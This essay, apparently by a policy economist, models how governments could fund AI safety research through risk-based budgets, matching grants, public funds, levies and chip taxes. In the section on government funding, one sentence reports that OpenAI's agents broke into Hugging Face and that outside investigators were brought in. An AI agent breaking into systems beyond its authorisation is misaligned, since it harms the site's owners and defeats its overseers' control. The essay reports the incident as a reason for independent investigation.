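Suppose one developer has a 2% risk of a $1,000bn disaster and another has a 10% risk. If the regulator can't tell them apart, the best it can do is require $17.9bn from each. Spending and expected losses then total $55.8bn. If it can tell them apart perfectly, it requires $6.9bn from the lower-risk developer and $23.0bn from the higher-risk one, and the total falls to $50.0bn.

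Suppose instead that it gets them the wrong way round 30% of the time. If it still requires $6.9bn and $23.0bn, the expected total is $59.6bn, which is higher than under the flat rate. If it allows for its own mistakes and requires $14.8bn and $20.3bn, the expected total is $55.1bn, slightly lower than under the flat rate. If it made errors only 10% of the time, it could require $10.3bn and $22.2bn, and the expected total would fall to $52.5bn.

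Budgets based on crude risk classes can work better than a flat rate, but the gain is small unless the classification is fairly reliable, and a regulator that trusts its classes too much does harm. The budgets for different classes should start close together and move further apart as the evidence improves.

The classes should rest on criteria an auditor can check, such as whether tests have ruled out that the model could seriously help someone build biological weapons, or whether the company uses the model internally with access to the code that trains it. Developers would still cluster just below each threshold, as Chinese companies clustered just above the R&D threshold for a tax cut. They would also have an incentive not to test for dangers, because finding one would raise their required budget. A regulator could remove much of this incentive by putting every untested model in the highest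 class.

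## Government funding, matching and taxes

Even a developer that spends generously on safety has reasons to keep its best findings to itself, or to choose research that mainly helps its own models. A government can fund research on the condition that researchers make the results public.

Outside money also makes it easier for researchers to criticise developers. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, OpenAI brought in two outside organisations to investigate. One was Redwood Research, a non-profit with a $36m grant from Coefficient Giving (Stan, 2026, *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*). An investigator with such funding can publish an embarrassing finding without losing its main source of income. A public body has the same advantage, but it still needs access. The UK AI Security Institute can't legally compel companies to share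 their models and relies on their goodwill (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026, *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*).

Some useful work has no buyer. Spotting new viruses sooner in hospitals would limit the harm from every company's models, but it wouldn't increase any developer's earnings. The UK government plans to spend £65m on tracking dangerous pathogens and developing medical countermeasures, and £120m on the AI Security Institute, according to EconoTimes' *UK Directs £415 Million in Listed AI Funding to Security Programs* (2026).

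### A match of $4 for every $1

In the running example, four developers who each stand to lose $200bn spend a combined $6.9bn on safety, while the best total for society is $23.0bn. If the government tries to narrow the gap by spending $5bn on research directly, the developers cut their own spending to $1.9bn, because they want a total of $6.9bn whoever pays for it. The risk stays at 5%. Economists call this crowding out. *On the Private Provision of Public Goods* (Bergstrom, Blume and Varian, 1986) showed that it can happen even when the government raises the money by taxing the contributors.

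Matching avoids the problem because the public money arrives only if the developers spend their own. If the government adds $4 for every $1, a developer's dollar buys $5 of research and lowers its own expected loss by 5 × 2e^(−*X*/10) dollars. It stops when

10e^(−*X*/10) = 1

This is also the condition for society's best total, so spending reaches 10 × ln 10, or $23.0bn. The developers pay a fifth of that, $4.6bn, and the public pays the other $18.4bn.

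The match ratio is based on how the losses from a disaster are divided. A disaster costs $1,000bn in total, of which each developer bears $200bn. So whenever a developer prevents $1 of expected harm to itself, it also prevents $4 of expected harm to everyone else. The match gives the developer the incentive it would have if it bore that $4 too.

| Policy | Developers spend | Public spends | Total | Risk left |
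|---|---|---|---|---|
| No public money | $6.9bn | $0 | $6.9bn | 5% |
| $5bn of public research | $1.9bn | $5bn | $6.9bn | 5% |
| $18.4bn of public research | $0 | $18.4bn | $18.4bn | 1.6% |
| Match of $4 for every $1 | $4.6bn | $18.4bn | $23.0bn | 1% |

### What could go wrong with the match

The government has to know what each developer stands to lose. If bankruptcy limited each developer's loss to $100bn, and outsiders bore the rest of the $1,000bn, the same match would produce only $16.1bn of spending. The right match would then be $9 for every $1. Developers also have a reason to understate what they could lose, because a developer with less at stake qualifies for a more generous match.

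Racing also makes matching less effective. If each dollar a developer spends on safety costs it another 50 cents in expected profit, a government match of $4 for every $1 raises total spending to $19.0bn. Reaching $23.0bn would take a match of $6.50.

The calculation also treats public money as free to raise. If each dollar of tax costs the economy $1.50, the best match falls to about $2 for every $1, and total spending is about $18bn.

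Honest reporting is probably the hardest condition to meet. If the government pays developers $4 for every $1 they spend on safety, a developer that relabels $100m of ordinary training as safety work collects $400m. That match is equivalent to an 80% tax credit on all safety spending, whereas the main US research credit has a rate of 20% and covers only spending above a base amount. Even modest subsidies attract false claims. Britain's tax authority estimated that error and fraud accounted for about 17% of the cost of its R&D tax reliefs in 2020–21.

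Paying the match into an independent research fund would remove most of the reward for cheating, since the developer wouldn't receive the money. Its relabelled $100m would still trigger $400m of public spending, but that money would go to real research. However, outside researchers often can't work on a developer's newest models, so the law would also have to require access.

If the government matched only what the developers spent above their original $6.9bn, the public cost would fall from $18.4bn to $12.9bn. But a developer could then save $2.5bn by dropping out, while its expected loss would rise by only $1.6bn. Matching only new spending therefore works only if the law also forbids developers from cutting their earlier spending.

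### Evidence on matching and crowding out

In the best-known test of matching, *Does Price Matter in Charitable Giving?* (2007), Dean Karlan and John List sent letters to about 50,000 past donors to a US political non-profit. Some letters offered no match, and others offered $1, $2 or $3 for every $1 given. Offering a match raised donations per letter by 19%, not counting the matching money, but the higher ratios did no better than $1 for $1.

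A more generous match, such as $4, can still be worthwhile even if it doesn't persuade anybody to give more. The running example produces a similar pattern. With no match, the developers spend $6.9bn. With a match of $1, they still spend $6.9bn, and the total doubles to $13.9bn. With higher ratios, they spend less of their own money, but the total keeps rising. The value of the match depends on whether the matching money would have gone to safety anyway.

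Small donors to political groups are also a poor guide to how companies behave. Evidence on public R&D funding is more relevant, though it covers all kinds of research. A 2000 review by Paul David, Bronwyn Hall and Andrew Toole found that public money seemed to replace private money in about a third of earlier studies. Later work is more encouraging. *The Intellectual Spoils of War?*, by Enrico Moretti, Claudia Steinwender and John Van Reenen, used changes in military budgets to study R&D across rich countries. It found that when government funding for an industry's R&D rose by 10%, companies in that industry increased their own R&D spending by roughly 5%.

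The size and timing of a grant also seem to matter. In *Financing Innovation*, Sabrina Howell (2017) compared small companies that narrowly won grants from the US Department of Energy with those that narrowly missed them. An early grant of about $150,000 roughly doubled a company's chance of later raising venture capital, but later grants of up to $1m had little effect. The early money let companies show that their ideas worked. Small grants might do the same for new safety organisations that have yet to convince a larger funder.

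Public money can also raise costs without producing much more research. The economist Austan Goolsbee argued in 1998 that much of the US government's R&D spending went into higher pay for scientists and engineers, because their number grows slowly. He calculated that studies ignoring this could overstate the spending's effect by 30% to 50%. AI safety could have the same problem, since experienced researchers are scarce and a $4 match would lead developers and public funds to bid for the same people.

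Charities may do less fundraising when they receive public grants. James Andreoni and Abigail Payne (2011) estimated that each extra dollar of government grants to US charities reduced other donations by about 75 cents, almost entirely because the charities cut back on fundraising. A government could avoid some of this loss by requiring non-profits that study AI safety to raise part of their budget from other sources.

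### When subsidies make a race more dangerous

Governments often help AI researchers by making chips cheaper, and this can backfire. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) models developers who buy compute and divide it between performance and safety. Better performance makes a developer more likely to win the race, while safety reduces the chance of a disaster. When compute gets cheaper, developers buy more for both purposes.

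Whether that helps depends on three numbers. A developer that uses 1% more compute for safety raises its odds of avoiding a disaster by α%. If it uses 1% more for performance, performance rises by β%. And each 1% rise in performance lowers the odds of avoiding a disaster by θ%, because a more powerful system is harder to make safe. For identical developers, cheaper compute makes AI safer only if

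α > θ × β

Suppose α and β are both 0.5, and a developer with a 90% chance of avoiding a disaster (odds of 9 to 1) doubles both its safety compute and its performance compute. If θ is 0.5, its odds improve to 10.7 to 1, and its chance rises to 91.5%. If θ is 1.5, its odds worsen to 7.6 to 1, and its chance falls to 88.3%, even though it uses twice as much compute for safety.

In the model, a very large subsidy to a single developer always makes AI safer, because rivals can barely compete and the favoured developer can concentrate on safety, but a smaller subsidy can increase the danger. Choosing the most careful developer doesn't reliably help. Suppose one developer expects to lose more from a disaster than its rival does, and so is more careful. Subsidising the careful developer often leads the rival to cut corners on safety to keep up, and the careful developer may not be able to make up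 for this. In many cases, the government does better to subsidise the less careful developer, which then has less need to cut corners.

Jensen and colleagues tested these results by computer for many combinations of values but did not prove them in general. The very large subsidy also works only if developers care about beating one another and gain nothing from stronger AI, which is hard to believe of any real company. I take the result as a warning against general compute subsidies and national champions, not as a case for funding careless companies.

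A match for safety spending mostly avoids the main danger because it doesn't make performance cheaper. But under the $4 match, the four developers spend $2.3bn less of their own money on safety than before, and they could use the savings to race. If they relabelled other work as safety, this would get worse, because the safety subsidy would become a general one.

### The Alignment Project and the AI Safety Fund

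The UK's Alignment Project, the largest shared public fund for alignment research, has grown from £15m to £27m, according to UK AISI. Its backers include OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, the Canadian and Australian governments' AI safety institutes, and several charities. Grants typically range from £50,000 to £1m. At launch, it also offered researchers up to £5m in cloud computing credits and a route to private venture capital, DIGIT reported.

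The first 60 projects include work that a developer would be unlikely to pay for on its own. The economists Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris lead a group studying how rules and incentives could keep AI systems under control. LawZero, a non-profit founded by Yoshua Bengio, is building a system whose reasoning people can inspect. One part of the system proposes hypotheses and another checks them.

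The project pools contributions but doesn't match them. If OpenAI gave another £1m, the British government would not have to add anything. The AI Security Institute runs the grants, which gives companies some distance from the research they pay for. When OpenAI contributed, it said the field needs "independent teams testing diverse assumptions" (quoted in Business Today, 2026).

A planned UK biosecurity laboratory looks more like a match, though the companies are offering more than the government. EconoTimes reports that the government will provide £100m, OpenAI will contribute £100m in compute and model credits, and Anthropic will give up to £100m in credits, access and technical support. Credits can cost a company much less than their stated value, particularly if its chips would otherwise be idle, so a matching scheme that counted them at full price would overpay.

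Developers also have a joint fund, the AI Safety Fund, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI set up in late 2023 with charities and the investor Jaan Tallinn. Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund initiates first round of research grants* puts it at over $10m. The forum is the companies' own association, but an outside body, the Meridian Institute, ran the fund at first. The latest grantees were chosen from more than 100 proposals, according to Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* of December 2025. Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund* says the money left after two rounds of grants will go to narrow projects on urgent problems.

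Together the two funds come to less than $50m, spread over several years, which is roughly what free riding would lead one to expect.

### Charities that own AI shares

Far more money could come from charities whose wealth depends on AI companies. The OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that kept part of OpenAI when the company restructured in 2025, had a stake worth about $167bn at the end of that year. That made it the largest US charity by assets, according to a *New York Times* report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). It gave away about $41m in 2025, or 0.02% of the stake's value.

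The OpenAI Foundation had started that year with only $14m on hand, but in March 2026 it promised at least $1bn in grants over the following year (Almeida, 2026). That money has to cover medical research, jobs and community programmes as well as AI model safety, which in the foundation's plans includes independent testing, industry standards and basic safety research. US law generally requires private foundations to pay out about 5% of their assets each year. The rule doesn't apply to the OpenAI Foundation because it is a public charity, but 5% of its holding would be more than $8bn.

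The OpenAI Foundation is wealthy, but its independence is less certain. Suppose a scientist with a grant from the foundation shows that OpenAI must withdraw its best model, and OpenAI's shares fall by 10%. The foundation's equity, worth $140bn at the end of 2025, would lose $14bn in value. Its staff might fund the scientist anyway, but a public agency would have no such loss to consider. Selling the shares gradually and spreading the money across other investments would reduce this conflict of interest.

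Other donors' wealth is tied to AI too. Alexander Berger, the chief executive of Coefficient Giving, expects fortunes made in AI to add about $40bn a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI go public. That projection covers all causes, and nobody has committed the money. Stan worries that independent scrutiny of AI companies now depends on their valuations. A crash would also slow the companies, so safety researchers might need less money for a while. It would be worse if shares fell because AI had done serious harm, since donors would become poorer just as safety work became urgent.

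### Who should pay

In the running example, funding the match from general taxation would leave the public worse off. The table shows each side's spending plus its expected losses, assuming that all taxpayers are outsiders and that developers can't pass the cost of a levy on to others.

| Policy | Cost to the four developers | Cost to everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| No match | $46.9bn | $10bn |
| Match paid from general taxes | $12.6bn | $20.4bn |
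| Match paid from a levy on developers | $31.0bn | $2bn |

If general taxes fund the match, the public pays $18.4bn but its expected loss falls by only $8bn, and most of the benefit goes to the developers' shareholders. A levy would leave both sides better off than having no match. The case for general taxation is stronger when outsiders have more at stake. If they stood to lose $4 trillion, the right match would be $23 for every $1, and taxpayers would still come out about $155bn ahead.

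A levy of $18.4bn is 9.2% of the four developers' combined revenue for one year, or 1.8% a year over five years. But companies may pass the cost of a levy on to their customers. When Britain introduced a 2% tax on the revenue of large search engines, social networks and online marketplaces in 2020, Google added 2% to the price of advertisements shown in Britain, and Amazon raised its fees for sellers by 2%. In the example, the public would be worse off than with no match if customers bore more than 43% of the levy.

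A revenue levy can also fall on the wrong companies. A developer training a dangerous model would pay nothing if it had no sales. A company that makes $2 of profit on every $100 of sales would lose most of its profit to a 1.8% levy. And a company that offers its AI for free inside a search engine could argue for years about how much of its revenue comes from AI.

Another possibility is the tax on AI chips that Jones suggested. It would reach a developer before it had any customers, and it would be fairly easy to collect because a few companies design and make nearly all the most advanced chips. To raise the same $18.4bn over five years, the tax would have to equal about 2.3% of what the four developers spend on compute. Jones finds spending 1% of US GDP, or more than $310bn a year, justified in most of his scenarios. Raising that much would take a tax of over 190%.

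At first, chipmakers might bear most of the cost of a tax on chips. Suppose a chip costs $10,000 to make but sells for $40,000 because demand exceeds supply. Buyers won't pay more than $40,000 including tax, so a tax of $4,000 leaves the seller with $36,000. Once supply catches up with demand and the price falls closer to the cost of production, the tax would mostly fall on developers and their customers.

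The work by Jensen and colleagues also bears on this choice, since a chip tax has the opposite effect of a compute subsidy. If cheaper compute would make the race more dangerous, the tax would make it safer even before the government spent the proceeds. But if compute helps safety research more than it adds to the danger of the race, the tax would do some harm unless the government refunded it on chips used for safety.

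Critics object that such a tax would also hit the many harmless uses of AI. Reason Foundation's *A ‘compute tax’ is the wrong answer* quotes a Brookings study that compares it to "taxing steel during the industrial revolution". This is a good argument against a high tax meant only to raise money, because taxing what companies buy usually does more damage than taxing what consumers buy. It is weaker against a tax of 2%, or one also meant to slow development. Much of the American debate over compute taxes is about lost jobs and lost income tax revenue, so even if Congress passed one, safety research might get none of the proceeds.

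A chip tax would be harder for one country to maintain alone than a revenue levy. Developers can put their next data centre abroad, and the US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, so an American tax would be hard to apply to chips sent overseas. When President Trump put a 25% tariff on some advanced AI chips in January 2026, he exempted those for US data centres. A levy on sales to a country's own residents is harder to avoid, because the company would have to give up those customers. But foreign governments can retaliate. Canada dropped its tax on digital services in June 2025 after Trump broke off trade talks over it.

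Small countries also have little financial reason to pay for safety research. If a country hosts none of the developers and would suffer $10bn of the $1,000bn loss, the first dollar it spends saves it only 10 cents. The United States, by contrast, has $900bn at stake if it hosts all four developers and bears half of the outsiders' losses. Its own interest would then justify total spending of $22.0bn, nearly as much as the whole world's interest would, so it could start without waiting for a treaty.
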